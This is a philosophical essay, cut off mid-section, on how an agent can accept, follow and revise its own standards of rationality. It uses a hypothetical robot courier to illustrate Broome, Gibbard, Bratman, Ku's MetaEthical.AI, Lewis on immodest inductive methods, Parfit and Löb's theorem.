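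John Broome's *Rationality Through Reasoning* (2013) begins with this gap. Broome asks how believing that you ought to do something causes you to intend to do it, and calls this the motivation question (quoted in Southwood, *The Motivation Question*). He argues that people can form the intention themselves, by reasoning, and sets aside the answer that they are simply disposed to form it. *Reasoning in attitudes* (Dietrich and Staras 2022) states the rule involved, the Enkratic Rule: from believing that you ought to do something, come to intend it. A courier with this rule that believes it ought to reopen such routes would form an intention to reopen them. But the rule isn't one of the courier's beliefs, so the belief alone can't guide the courier.

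It is also unclear what the belief is about. Suppose two couriers have identical tallies and agree about every road and every journey. One concludes that the threshold should be eight, while the other keeps ten because it gives more weight to arriving at a predictable time. Gibbard (2007), in *Thinking How to Live with Each Other*, describes moral disagreements of this kind, such as whether pleasure is the only thing worth wanting for its own sake. The person who is wrong may know all the natural facts, understand the concepts and make no error of logic. If the two sides disagree about a further fact, it seems people could know it only through some power of intuition. A designer can give the courier a camera for detecting floods, but not a sensor for the correct threshold. This doesn't refute the belief view, since arithmetic doesn't require a sensor either, but it leaves the designer with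 no obvious way to make the belief reliable.

### A preference about one's own states

Doyle's theory suggests that the courier prefers total states in which its threshold is eight. After the breach, it is in a state it ranks below another. If it can choose its next state, it moves to the better one. If it can't, it resembles Jeffrey's reluctant smoker, who would rather have different preferences from the ones he acts on.

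An agent can prefer to have a threshold without thinking it correct. Suppose the manufacturer promises a bigger battery to every courier that keeps its threshold at ten. The courier may then prefer to keep the threshold and get the battery, while still thinking that ten is the wrong number for deciding when to reconsider.

An agent whose standard is just a preference over total states can also miss its own mistakes. Suppose the courier ignores the nine-minute saving, happens to pass a free charging point as a result, and ends up in a state it ranks higher than the one it would otherwise have reached. Judged only by that ranking, the courier did nothing wrong. If it accepted the eight-minute standard, it would think it had made a mistake and been lucky.

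One could restrict the comparison to states that differ only in their threshold. This deals with the battery and the charging point, but the courier might still treat its threshold as a matter of taste. People can prefer to be trusting without thinking suspicious people are irrational.

### A policy

Bratman extended his theory of intention to questions of this kind in a series of essays, including *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000). He defines a policy as an intention with a general content, such as to wear a seat belt whenever one drives. A policy can also be about which of one's desires to treat as reasons in deliberation, and Bratman calls this a self-governing policy. A man with a quick temper might have a policy of giving no weight to his desire for revenge. He will still feel the desire, but he won't count the harm to his enemy as a point in favour of a plan.

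This is partly a response to Watson's objection that Frankfurt's second-order desires have no special authority. Bratman argues that policies have authority because they connect a person's earlier and later decisions. A policy adopted today refers to later decisions, and those decisions refer back to it. Lockean theories of personal identity hold that such connections help make someone the same person over time. A policy that maintains them therefore has a better claim than a passing desire to represent where the person stands. Bratman adds that the person must be satisfied with the policy, which roughly means that it doesn't conflict with their other self-governing policies.

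The courier's policy would be to treat any saving of at least eight minutes as a reason to think again. If it breaches the policy, it has failed to carry out an intention. The demands on intentions, which Bratman defends separately, also apply to this one. Means-end coherence requires the courier to find some way to carry out its policy, so it might ask an engineer to lower the override. A courier with only the belief could log the error every day without ever asking for the override to be lowered.

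But suppose the engineer refuses and the courier becomes certain that the override will always block such messages. The courier can't keep intending to do what it believes is impossible, so it has to give up the policy. It could still think that eight is the correct threshold, just as a prisoner can think that he ought to visit his mother. An agent can therefore still accept a standard after giving up a policy of following it.

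Someone can also have a policy without thinking that anyone else is wrong to lack it. Bratman emphasises that people's judgements about value often leave open how much weight to give to different things. Someone may judge that music and medicine are both worth devoting a life to, and adopt a policy of putting music first, without having to think that doctors are making a mistake. Accepting a standard of rationality seems to involve a stronger claim, since a person who thinks it irrational to believe a contradiction usually thinks it irrational for everyone.

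### Accepting a norm

In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), Gibbard asks what it is to judge that something is rational, rather than what it is for something to be rational. His simple first answer, as Sinnott-Armstrong sets it out in *Some Problems for Gibbard's Norm-Expressivism* (1993), is that to think an act rational is to accept norms that permit it, and to call it rational is to express that acceptance. On this view, the speaker isn't stating a fact, so what he says is neither true nor false. Theories of this kind are called expressivist.

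Gibbard defines acceptance as whatever state of mind produces a "syndrome of avowal and governance". Both parts come from the way people talk over situations that they aren't in:

- Avowal: the person is disposed to state the norm in an open discussion, in which people don't censor themselves and expect one another to be consistent.
- Governance: what people work out in such discussions influences what they do, think and feel when they are later in a similar situation.

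For example, if friends conclude from a discussion that they ought to give to famine relief, and this moves one of them to give during the next famine, the norm governs her. Someone who smokes out of habit needn't accept any norm about smoking, because discussion didn't lead him to smoke.

Gibbard also distinguishes accepting a norm from being in its grip. He discusses the psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which many people gave what they took to be painful electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. In a calm discussion, they would have agreed that they shouldn't do this. They accepted a norm against hurting people, but were more strongly in the grip of norms of obedience and politeness. On this account, a person who breaks a norm he accepts will usually feel some pull to comply, and will afterwards agree that what he did made no sense.

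To accept norms in this way, the courier needs other agents to talk to. Suppose the couriers at the depot discuss yesterday's deliveries, and ours avows a norm by telling a colleague that it should have reopened its route for nine minutes. The fixed override prevents the discussion from affecting what our courier does on the road, so the norm doesn't govern it. By Gibbard's definition, the courier therefore doesn't accept the norm, however firmly it states it. If an engineer let the courier's conclusions set the threshold, the courier could accept the norm and still occasionally break it when heavy traffic left no time to apply those conclusions.

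Gibbard can also distinguish a standard of rationality from a personal commitment. Sinnott-Armstrong's example is someone who accepts a norm against drinking alcohol without thinking that everyone else must accept it too. Gibbard calls this an existential commitment, and explains the difference by higher-order norms, which are norms about which norms to accept:

- The person treats a norm as a requirement of rationality if he also accepts higher-order norms that require its acceptance.
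- He treats it as an existential commitment if his higher-order norms permit him to accept it, but also permit at least one incompatible alternative.

The two couriers with identical tallies could each treat their own threshold as an existential commitment, and would then have nothing to argue about.

Sinnott-Armstrong replies that the higher-order norm might itself be optional. A pacifist might accept a norm against volunteering for war and a second norm that requires everyone to accept the first, but regard the second as a personal commitment. Such a pacifist doesn't think volunteering is irrational. A third norm requiring everyone to accept the second would help only if it weren't optional either, which would take a fourth norm, and so on. Gibbard might be able to stop this regress with a norm that requires everyone to accept both the norm against volunteering and the requirement itself,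 much as one of Doyle's laws can protect itself from repeal. But it would be odd for an ordinary pacifist to have such a norm in mind.

### Norms inside arguments

A better-known objection to expressivism concerns sentences in which "ought" or "rational" appears without the speaker judging anything to be so. Consider this argument:

1. The courier ought to reopen its route.
2. If the courier ought to reopen its route, it ought to warn the clinic.
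3. So the courier ought to warn the clinic.

The argument is clearly valid. On the simple account, the first line expresses acceptance of a norm that requires reopening the route. But somebody can accept the second line while thinking the courier should drive on, so "ought to reopen its route" can't express that acceptance in the second line. If the words mean different things in the two lines, the argument relies on an ambiguity and isn't valid. Philosophers call this the embedding problem.

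Gibbard's reply changes what a normative judgement consists in. Instead of accepting one particular norm, the thinker rules out combinations of facts and norms. Suppose the saving is either nine or twelve minutes, and the only two norms in question are to reopen the route at eight minutes or at ten:

| Saving | Norm: reopen at eight | Norm: reopen at ten |
|---|---|---|
| Nine minutes | Reopen | Drive on |
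| Twelve minutes | Reopen | Reopen |

Judging that the courier ought to reopen its route means ruling out the one combination of saving and norm in which it should drive on. The courier can make this judgement before it knows the size of the saving or has settled on a norm. If it then learns that the saving is nine minutes, only the eight-minute norm is left.

The argument about the clinic works the same way. The first line rules out every combination in which reopening isn't required. The second rules out those in which reopening is required but warning the clinic isn't. Together they rule out every combination in which warning the clinic isn't required, so anyone who accepts both lines has already ruled out everything the conclusion rules out.

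Sinnott-Armstrong agrees that this explains which arguments are valid, but doubts that the explanation requires expressivism. One could analyse beliefs about causes as ruling out combinations of causal laws and other facts, but nobody would conclude from this that causal claims state no facts. A judgement could also both state a fact about what is rational and express the speaker's endorsement. Gibbard's argument that pure description leaves out the endorsement doesn't count against a theory that includes both.

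He also asks what is wrong with inconsistent judgements if they are neither true nor false. Gibbard's answer is practical: people who contradict themselves lose credibility and the benefits of discussion. But Sinnott-Armstrong points out that listeners may not notice a contradiction, and that people don't stop talking to their boss because his views are inconsistent. Something is wrong with those views even when they do the boss no harm.

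The link with motivation causes a further problem. Sinnott-Armstrong imagines concluding, after a discussion, that he is morally required to report his betting income to the tax authorities, though he has no motivation to do so and is sure that he won't get caught or feel guilty. If accepting a norm requires being governed by it, Gibbard has to deny that Sinnott-Armstrong accepts this one. If a disposition to avow the norm is enough, the theory is no longer distinctively expressivist, since its opponents agree that people tend to state what they believe. Avowal is also an unreliable sign of acceptance, since students often defend an extreme position in class to see whether it holds up. Sinnott-Armstrong concludes that Gibbard solves some of the problems of older expressivist theories, but in effect gives up expressivism to do so.

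Railton (1992), in *Nonfactualism about normative discourse*, worries about words that people use both to explain and to judge. Someone who speaks of "the reason it turned back" may be explaining what the courier did or claiming that it did the right thing. Gibbard's theory seems to require a separate concept of a reason for each use, and it would require two concepts for many other words as well.

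Gibbard's *Concepts of Concepts as Normative* (2009) describes accepting a system of norms as a first approximation. His earlier book *Thinking How to Live* (2003) explains judgements about what to do in terms of plans. This brings him closer to Bratman and may also give him a better account of inconsistency, because conflicting plans can't all succeed, whether or not anyone notices the conflict.

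A robot designer can avoid some of this dispute. The designer doesn't have to decide whether the unmoved taxpayer "really" accepts his norm, because avowal and governance can be separate parts of a program. The four kinds of state would make the courier react differently to its own breach and to a colleague that keeps its threshold at ten:

| What the courier has | After its own breach | Towards a colleague with a threshold of ten |
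|---|---|---|
| A belief | Records an error | Thinks its colleague is mistaken |
| A preference | Moves to a state it ranks higher, if it can | Needn't have any view |
| A policy | Looks for a way to comply next time | Needn't have any view |
| A norm that it accepts as a requirement of rationality | Admits the error and feels some pull to do better | Tells its colleague to change |

A courier meant to revise its own standards would probably need more than one of these states of mind. The belief can remain when the courier is unable to comply, which is useful if an engineer later asks what should change. The policy leads the courier to act on the problem in the meantime.

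### The tortoise and the regress of premises

All four states involve some attitude towards the standard. Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) shows why not every rational agent needs such an attitude, even though without one its thoughts might seem merely to cause one another.

Achilles and the Tortoise discuss a step from Euclid. A is the principle that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other. B is the claim that two sides of a triangle are equal to the same thing. Z is the conclusion that the two sides are equal to each other. The Tortoise accepts A and B, but not the following claim:

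(C) If A and B are true, Z must be true.

Achilles asks the Tortoise to accept C, and it agrees. It then points out that it still needn't accept Z unless it also accepts D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Achilles writes down D, and then has to write down E for the same reason. When the narrator returns some time later, Achilles is still writing and has more than a thousand steps in his notebook.

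The courier would have the same trouble if it could act only on standards it represented. Suppose it believes that the saving is nine minutes and that it should reopen its route for any saving of eight or more. To form an intention from these beliefs, it would need a further belief that they support the intention, then another about that belief, and so on, so it would never leave the river road. At some point, it has to move from its premises to its conclusion without treating that step as another premise.

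### Following a rule without representing it

Broome (2016), in *Responses*, argues that reasoning doesn't depend on having a belief about how one's attitudes should fit together. His example is someone who intends to raise money for famine relief, believes that running a sponsored marathon is the best way to do it, and comes to intend to run one. Broome considers two beliefs that might control this step:

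- "If I raise money, and running a marathon is the best way to raise it, then I will run a marathon." She may not believe this, since she probably doesn't always take the best means to her ends. Even if she does believe it, it could just as well lead her to predict that she will run as to intend to.
- "Rationality requires me to intend to run a marathon if I have this intention and this belief." To think this, she needs the concepts of rationality, requirement, belief and intention. Children can work out how to get what they want before they have those concepts.

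Broome instead proposes that she follows a rule. The rule operates on what he calls marked contents, each of which pairs a proposition with the kind of attitude she has towards it. ⟨I run a marathon; intention⟩ and ⟨I run a marathon; belief⟩ are different marked contents, so the rule can lead her to the intention rather than the belief. To follow the rule, she must be disposed to draw the conclusion, and the conclusion must seem right to her.

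Broome doesn't use "seem right" to describe a feeling. Suppose a pupil answers "1004" when asked to add 2 to 1000. If he picked a number at random, there is nothing to check. If he was adding, he recognises that his answer could be wrong and that he might get a different one if he tried again. He may add up a long column of figures several times and settle on the answer that keeps coming up. Broome takes that stable answer to be right by the pupil's own rule, even if the rule isn't ordinary addition.

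Following a rule doesn't require approving of it. In *Comments on Boghossian*, Broome (2012) describes someone who avoids stepping on the lines in the pavement. She shortens her stride to miss a line, and if she does step on one, it seems wrong to her. But she may think she has no reason to avoid the lines, and may even tell herself off for playing the game.

The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that a reasoner needs a belief about how propositions are related. Broome rejects this view, but Pettit claims in the abstract of *Broome on reasoning and rule-following* that Broome's theory is consistent with it. Broome grants that anybody who reasons from beliefs to a new belief believes, at least implicitly, that the premises imply the conclusion. He says this belief comes with the disposition but isn't what makes the process reasoning. Similarly, he notes, every human being is a biped, but having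 two legs isn't what gives people the right to vote. He thinks reasoning that ends in an intention needn't involve a linking belief.

Broome's account describes a state between conforming to a standard and representing it. The courier's override only conforms, because it compares nine with ten and cannot treat the result as a possible mistake. If the courier instead estimated each saving several times, noticed when the answers differed, and withdrew a decision that the estimates no longer supported, it would come close to following a rule in Broome's sense, although it would still have no belief about the rule.

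However, this kind of checking catches only some mistakes. Broome distinguishes following a rule incorrectly from following an incorrect rule. If the courier misreads nine minutes as six, it can correct the mistake by rereading the message. But if its threshold should be eight rather than ten, it will keep getting the same wrong answer however often it checks its sums. To discover that the rule is wrong, it has to be able to think about the rule. Carroll and Broome show that an agent can reason well without representing its standards, but they don't show that it can improve those standards without representing them.

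Broome accepts that people can choose which rule to follow, and says they must have some way of identifying rules to themselves. Choosing a rule is like choosing whether to walk or run, in that people know which they have chosen without planning every movement of their legs. An agent that could revise its standards might therefore need only a rough label for each rule and some evidence of how well the rule works.

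### Reasoning in attitudes and reasoning about them

Dietrich and Staras turn Broome's account into a formal model. Let M be the set of all attitudes that an agent could have. Its constitution, C, is the set that it actually has. This corresponds to Doyle's total state, and not to what he calls a constitution. A rule is a pair (P, k), where P is a set of premise attitudes and k is a conclusion. Applying the rule changes C to C⁺:

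- C⁺ = C ∪ {k}, if P ⊆ C and k ∉ C
- C⁺ = C otherwise

If the agent has all the premises in P and lacks the conclusion k, it gains k. For example, P might contain the belief that it ought to pay its taxes, and k might be the intention to pay them.

They use this example to distinguish reasoning in attitudes from reasoning about them. A taxpayer who reasons in attitudes might think, "I ought to pay taxes. So, I shall pay taxes." She starts with a belief and forms a new intention. If she reasons about her attitudes, she thinks, "I believe I ought to pay taxes. So, I intend to pay taxes." This gives her only a belief about what she intends, which may be false because she may not have formed the intention yet.

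BDI logics, they argue, model reasoning about attitudes. A logic may include the following entailment, where p says that she ought to pay and q that she will:

B(p) ⊨ I(q)

This states that any agent with the belief also has the intention, which is true of agents that are already rational, but it doesn't describe how someone with only the belief acquires the intention. Dietrich and Staras note that reasoning in attitudes matters most when the attitudes aren't in order, which is when reasoning about them works less well. This helps explain the odd position of Rao and Georgeff's agent. It believes the axioms of its own rationality and can use them to predict that it will keep its intentions, but such predictions wouldn't restore an intention it had wrongly dropped.

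Nor can one save the logic by reading it only as a prediction of which attitudes an agent will end up with, because reasoning often involves a choice. Dietrich and Staras adapt an example from Broome. Someone intends to visit Venice and believes that she can only go by boat or by train and that both are equally good. She can reason to an intention to take the boat or to an intention to take the train, and her attitudes entail neither. They also have to explain why she doesn't form both intentions, one after the other. They consider four possibilities:

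- She first forms a broad intention to take a boat or a train, which she later narrows down.
- She reasons partly from the absence of an intention to take either, and the absence ends when she forms one.
- Once she intends to take the boat, she remembers this, and it no longer seems right to conclude that she will take the train.
- She has an extra premise, the belief that she doesn't yet intend either. Forming an intention makes this belief false.

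Doyle's simple reasons can also depend on the absence of a mental state. Dietrich and Staras doubt that this is reasoning in Broome's sense, because nobody can bring an absence to mind. The last possibility they consider replaces the absence with a belief about it, but then the traveller needs a belief about her own mind to choose between a boat and a train. If they are right that she needs this belief as a premise to reason correctly, even ordinary decisions involve some self-representation. The belief would still be about which intentions she has, not about the standards they should meet.

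Two features of the model limit what it can explain about revising standards. First, the agent's rules form a separate set, S, which doesn't change as the agent reasons, so the agent can't reason its way to a new rule. Doyle's laws of thought, by contrast, are among the agent's attitudes. Second, reasoning in this model only adds attitudes. The courier could reason its way to an intention to use a threshold of eight, but it couldn't drop its intention to use ten by reasoning. Some philosophers count giving up an attitude as reasoning, and a theory of self-revision seems to need either their view or a separate account of how agents give up attitudes.

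### Finding an agent's standards from the outside

If people follow many of their standards without stating them, an observer might have to infer the standards from how people think and act. June Ku, who has a background in programming and academic philosophy, proposed a procedure for this called MetaEthical.AI in *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (2019). The procedure is meant to give an AI system a goal based on what people would value if they met their own standards better. Ku wrote it as a computer program, which makes it unusually explicit.

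The procedure starts with a model of the causes at work in a person's brain. Ku's outline, *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, describes how to match the brain to a decision algorithm, which is a description in terms of degrees of belief, preferences and decisions. The match has to pass a strict test. One can let the brain run for a moment and then translate its new state into the terms of the algorithm, or one can translate first and then run the algorithm. Both routes must always lead to the same result. Of the algorithms that pass, the best match is the one that does best on these criteria:

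- It gives a highly compressed description of how the brain changes from one state to the next.
- Its degrees of belief are coherent.
- It is good at achieving its aims, including its higher-order ones.
- It explains as much as possible of what the brain does.

The higher-order aims are the ones that matter for standards of rationality. Ku explains that they apply when a person is choosing values or ways of making decisions, not when choosing an action. On this account, accepting a standard means having a decision algorithm in which such an aim plays a part. The aim is close to Doyle's preferences about one's own states, except that the person need not be able to put it into words.

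The next step is to find the person's rational values. The procedure simulates every way the person could continue from now on and combines the values they would have in each continuation. A continuation counts for more if it better satisfies the person's own higher-order criteria, is more likely, and introduces less unrelated distortion. A distortion is a change in values that doesn't come from satisfying those criteria, such as one caused by noise or a mere association of ideas.

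Ku's proposal is about human brains, but the courier can illustrate it. Suppose that its higher-order aim is to waste as little time as possible, that it has three possible continuations, and, purely for illustration, that the three weights multiply:

| Continuation | Satisfies its criteria | Free of distortion | Likelihood | Weight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Studies its tally and moves to eight minutes | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.243 |
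| Never studies its tally and stays at ten | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.240 |
| Moves to two minutes because of a faulty clock | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 |

The courier is twice as likely to stay at ten as to move to eight, but moving to eight counts for slightly more. The faulty clock hardly counts.

Because the matching criteria favour algorithms that achieve their aims, they also favour interpretations on which an agent rarely breaks its own standard. If the courier talked about a threshold of eight but its conclusions never influenced its driving, an algorithm with that aim would look very bad at achieving it, so the procedure would tend to attribute some other aim to the courier, or none. Gibbard's requirement that a norm govern an agent leads to a similar result.

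Ku assumes unlimited computation and a complete, low-level causal model of the world and of the adult human brains in it. The program is written in setlX, a little-known language based on set theory. When Ku discussed the first post with readers, about 42% of the program's procedures had an automated test. These were mostly the easier ones, because code meant for an infinitely powerful computer is hard to test on an ordinary one. Nobody has run the whole program on a brain, so the case for it rests on philosophical argument.

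One reader expected the program to contain steps that nobody knows how to compute, such as mapping a brain to the values of its rational self. Ku asked the reader to name a specific function and said that, as far as Ku knew, the only uncomputable quantity was Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Ku would replace it with a finite approximation. The rest should be computable in principle, though it might take an absurdly long time.

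Another reader noticed that the method for combining people's values only ranks outcomes, so it can't determine whether a middling outcome is better than an even chance of the best or the worst. Ku agreed and said the rankings would probably have to cover gambles too. The same reader pointed out that the compromise between people depends on which outcomes the model treats as the same. Ku replied that the first version takes the division of the world into outcomes as given.

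In the discussion of a later talk, a reader argued that people's moral views depend heavily on the status games they are caught up in, and that some people want to protect their views from further reflection. Ku answered that such influences are distortions, and that a person's conscious wishes count for little unless the standards that person implicitly appeals to in reflection support those wishes. The procedure could therefore override a person's sincere wish to stop reflecting, based on that person's own standards. Whether that respects the person depends on how confident one can be that the procedure has found the right standards.

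One reader asked how to tell a distortion from a genuine value, since the same tendency may be a bias in one person and a taste in another, and such quirks seem to make up much of people's individuality. Ku replied that only the person's own higher-order criteria determine what counts as a distortion, rather than a list of biases or a universal ideal. Ku expects these criteria to differ somewhat from person to person. A criterion that is overridden by others is more like a reason outweighed by stronger ones than a distortion. To judge whether the criteria themselves are rational, Ku says, one would need further higher-order criteria or a criterion that applies to itself.

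## What happens when an agent judges its standards by those same standards?

When an agent judges a standard by that same standard, the result may be approval, a recommendation to replace the standard, or no verdict. Ratified choice relies on a state of mind's approval of itself. Such self-approval is worth less the more easily a bad standard can achieve it.

### A method that rates itself most accurate

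In *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), the philosopher David Lewis asks what happens when people use inductive methods to judge one another and themselves. An inductive method is a rule for how strongly to believe a hypothesis given the evidence. People can use one to estimate the speed of a racehorse or the accuracy of inductive methods, including the one they are using. A method recommends whichever method is most accurate by its own estimates, and Lewis calls it immodest if it recommends itself. He compares this to consumer magazines that rank consumer magazines, since readers must already know which magazine to read before they can look up which one to read.

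Lewis tries this out on a family of rules from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Each rule adds λ imaginary observations, divided equally among the possible outcomes, to the real ones, and uses each outcome's share of the total as its probability. A larger λ makes the rule slower to learn from experience.

Suppose the courier robot has made six deliveries by the river road, five on time and one late, and wants to estimate how often it will be on time over a very large number of deliveries. With λ = 2, it adds one imaginary delivery of each kind and gets 6/8, or 75%. To rate the rules, it also needs to estimate q, the chance that two deliveries picked at random have the same outcome. By the same rule, this is:

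q = (6/8 × 7/9) + (2/8 × 3/9) = 2/3

For two outcomes, Lewis's formula for the expected squared error of a rule λ′ that learns from samples of t deliveries becomes:

error(λ′) = [t(1 − q) + λ′²(q − ½)] / [2(t + λ′)²]

The first part of the numerator is the error that comes from the luck of small samples. The second is the error that comes from the imaginary deliveries, which pull every estimate towards one half. With t = 4, the rules λ = 2 and λ = 8 rate themselves and their rivals as follows:

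| Rule | Its estimate of on-time deliveries | Expected error, as rated by λ = 2 | Expected error, as rated by λ = 8 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| λ = 0 | 83% | 0.042 | 0.054 |
| λ = 2 | 75% | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| λ = 6 | 67% | 0.037 | 0.021 |
| λ = 8 | 64% | 0.042 | 0.022 |

The error is lowest when λ′ = (1 − q)/(q − ½). A courier that estimates q with the rule λ = 2 gets λ′ = 2, so by its own standard it should keep that rule. A courier that trusts λ = 8 estimates q at 4/7 and gets λ′ = 6, so it should switch to 6. It would then get about 4.6, and each further switch would bring it closer to 2.

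Lewis argues that nobody can keep trusting a method unless it is immodest. If *Consumer Bulletin* rated *Consumer Reports* a best buy and itself unacceptable, its readers couldn't completely trust it afterwards. Any who believed its ratings would switch to *Consumer Reports*.

### Why self-approval is weak evidence

But a method doesn't have to be good to be immodest. Lewis repeats a story about a crystal-gazer who used her crystal ball to check whether crystal-gazing is reliable and got the answer yes.

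Carnap's rules have the same problem. Suppose the courier has made only two deliveries, both on time. The rule λ = 0 adds no imaginary deliveries, so a courier using it is certain that every future delivery will be on time. It also estimates q at 1 and expects the rule to have zero error. With the more sensible rule λ = 2, the courier gives the next delivery a 75% chance of being on time, but it estimates q at 0.7 and so calculates that it should switch to λ = 1.5. Using λ = 1.5, it calculates that it should switch to 1.1. A courier that kept switching this way would move towards λ = 0, and so towards certainty based on only two deliveries.

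Lewis proves that, for a finite population and this measure of error, exactly one of Carnap's rules is immodest on any given evidence. When there is no evidence, or every observation has the same outcome, that rule is λ = 0, which he considers extremely unreasonable. He still thinks an adequate method must be immodest, so he suggests looking beyond Carnap's rules or changing the measure of error. He prefers to change the measure, because Carnap used squared error without arguing for it.

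The courier's ten-minute threshold could pass a similar test for a bad reason. Suppose the courier applies the threshold to every question, including whether to change the threshold, and that an eight-minute threshold would save it five minutes a day. Because that saving is less than ten minutes, the courier never considers the change. The threshold passes only because it prevents its own review. Comparing journey times under both thresholds would give the courier better evidence, though it would still need some standard for judging the comparison.

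### Standards that recommend their own replacement

The rule λ = 8 recommends a rival because the rival is more accurate by the rule's own estimates. A standard can also recommend a rival because having the first standard has bad effects, whether or not it is accurate. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) discusses this possibility for the self-interest theory, according to which each person's supremely rational aim is that his own life go as well as possible.

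In an example Parfit takes from the economist Thomas Schelling, an armed robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to kill the man's children unless he opens the safe. The police are on their way, but won't arrive in time. If the man gives in, the robber may well kill the whole family to get rid of witnesses. The man therefore takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational. He tells the robber that he loves his children and so would like the robber to kill them. Threats no longer work on him, and the robber's best option is to run away.

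The man was rational to take the drug, because it gave him and his children the best chance. But Parfit holds that what he does under its influence is still irrational. The philosopher David Gauthier had argued that if it is rational to acquire a disposition, it is rational to act on it. Parfit replies with cases in which someone gains by becoming a person who ignores threats, since others then stop threatening him. If somebody threatens him anyway, and he will die unless he gives in, ignoring the threat is still irrational under the theory.

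Parfit argues that such cases don't refute the self-interest theory. The theory gives people an aim but doesn't require them always to reason in terms of it. If reasoning differently would make their lives go better, the theory implies that they should learn to do so. It may even imply that they should stop believing the theory. Parfit imagines that Satan rules the universe and makes belief in the best theory of rationality have bad effects by that theory's own standards. Satan could do this to any theory, including the true one, so a theory that recommends disbelief in itself isn't necessarily false.

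Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, take a stricter view. They consider a decision theory in some sense inconsistent if it recommends switching to another. One of their examples is a game with a perfect predictor, who tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks the player for $10. On tails, the predictor gives the player $100, but only if the player would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth:

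½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45

Once the coin has landed heads, though, paying only loses the agent $10, and an agent that follows either of the two most popular decision theories will refuse. Before the toss, such an agent therefore has a reason to change itself into one that will pay. Demski and colleagues prefer updateless decision theory, under which an agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit to before it knew its situation. An updateless agent pays without having to change itself first.

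The disagreement is partly about what a theory of rationality is for. Parfit wants to know which theory is true, and a true theory might be harmful to believe. A designer wants to know how an agent will behave next year, and an agent that can change itself probably won't keep a standard that recommends its own removal. Either way, the agent's reason for switching matters. A courier that moves from λ = 8 to λ = 6 thinks its new rule will give better answers, but the man who takes the drug doesn't think it will improve his judgement.

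### Can a planner defend the norms of planning?

In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman (2017) asks whether planners who reflected on the norms of consistency, means-end coherence and stability would still endorse them. He first argues that the benefits of planning give people good reason to be planners and to follow such norms in general.

But this doesn't explain why agents should follow the norms in each case. Bratman's 1987 book describes a man who plays two video games at once, one with each hand. He wins a prize if he hits the target in either game, but the games are linked so that he can't hit both. It makes sense for him to try for both. Bratman concludes that he doesn't intend to hit either, since intending both would be inconsistent. A critic might ask what would be so bad about intending both, since it wouldn't lower his chances of a prize.

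The philosophers Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny have raised this kind of challenge. On their view, people have reasons to do particular things, such as take the medicine that will cure them, but no further reason to keep their attitudes coherent. Kolodny describes caring about coherence for its own sake as a concern for "psychic tidiness". If he is right, Bratman has shown only that the norms are useful, and Smart's complaint about rule-worship applies whenever breaking a norm would do no harm.

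Bratman agrees that the benefits aren't enough, and adds an argument from self-governance. To govern her own life, a person needs a standpoint that guides what she does. If she intends two things she believes she can't do together, she has no clear standpoint on which to do. The norms of consistency and means-end coherence therefore correspond to conditions she must meet to govern herself. If she has a reason to govern herself, she has a reason to meet those conditions in the particular case, even when failing to meet them would do her no other harm.

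Bratman extends this to the stability of plans. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to choose between staying with his mother and leaving to join the Free French. Suppose he decides to stay, and the next morning the reasons for staying still seem neither better nor worse than the reasons for leaving. Sartre thought a past resolution has no force of its own. Bratman disagrees, because someone who keeps switching between such options isn't governing his life over time. His position, which he calls a modest conservatism about plans, lets people change course when they learn something new.

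A planner uses these norms as she reflects on them, which might make the argument seem circular, but Bratman asks only whether the norms are stable for someone who already plans, much as Christine Korsgaard asks whether morality can survive reflection. The norms could have failed this test if the planner had found nothing in their favour except tidiness. Bratman also argues that there is rational pressure on planners to aim at governing themselves over time, but only on those who already have the capacity to do so. He doesn't argue that every agent ought to acquire that capacity.

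Bratman's argument is better than the crystal-gazer's, because coordination and self-governance are reasons that don't just repeat the norms. But a drifter who values spontaneity and drops every plan that bores him might approve of his own norm too. Bratman can reply that the drifter doesn't govern his life over time, but the drifter may not want to. So the argument gives planners a reason to keep their norms without showing that the drifter is mistaken by his own norms.

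It also doesn't settle whether the courier has a reason to keep to its threshold when that means passing up an obvious saving. A person might have such a reason, because keeping to her policies is part of governing her life. The courier has that reason only if governing itself is one of its aims, and its designer hasn't given it that aim.

### Löb's theorem

Some agents could demand proof, rather than just good reasons, for keeping a standard. Suppose a robot courier carries radioactive medicine, and its designer allows it to act only when it has proved that the medicine will stay sealed. Before handing over to a newer robot, it must prove that this is safe too. Löb's theorem, published by Martin Löb in 1955, makes that hard.

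Let T be a theory with axioms that a computer can list and enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs. Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, is the usual example. Write □φ for "T proves φ". Löb's theorem is:

If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

The formula □φ → φ means that if T proves φ, then φ is true. People who trust T would accept this for every φ, including statements that T can't prove. But by Löb's theorem, T can prove the formula only for statements that T already proves.

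Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, sets out the proof and the conditions it depends on:

- Self-reference: for any φ, there is a sentence ψ that T proves equivalent to □ψ → φ. In words, ψ is "If T proves this sentence, then φ."
- Necessitation: if T proves a statement, T also proves that it proves it.
- Distribution: T proves □(α → β) → (□α → □β).
- Introspection: T proves □α → □□α.

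Now suppose that T proves □φ → φ. The argument then runs as follows, with every line provable in T:

1. ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ), by self-reference.
2. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ), from line 1 by necessitation and distribution.
3. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), from line 2 by distribution.
4. □ψ → □φ, from line 3, because introspection supplies □□ψ.
5. □ψ → φ, from line 4 and the supposition.
6. ψ, from lines 1 and 5.
7. □ψ, from line 6 by necessitation.
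8. φ, from lines 5 and 7.

When φ is "0 = 1", T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only if T proves that 0 = 1. A consistent theory of this kind therefore can't prove that everything it proves is true. It can't even prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

### A successor that the courier can't approve

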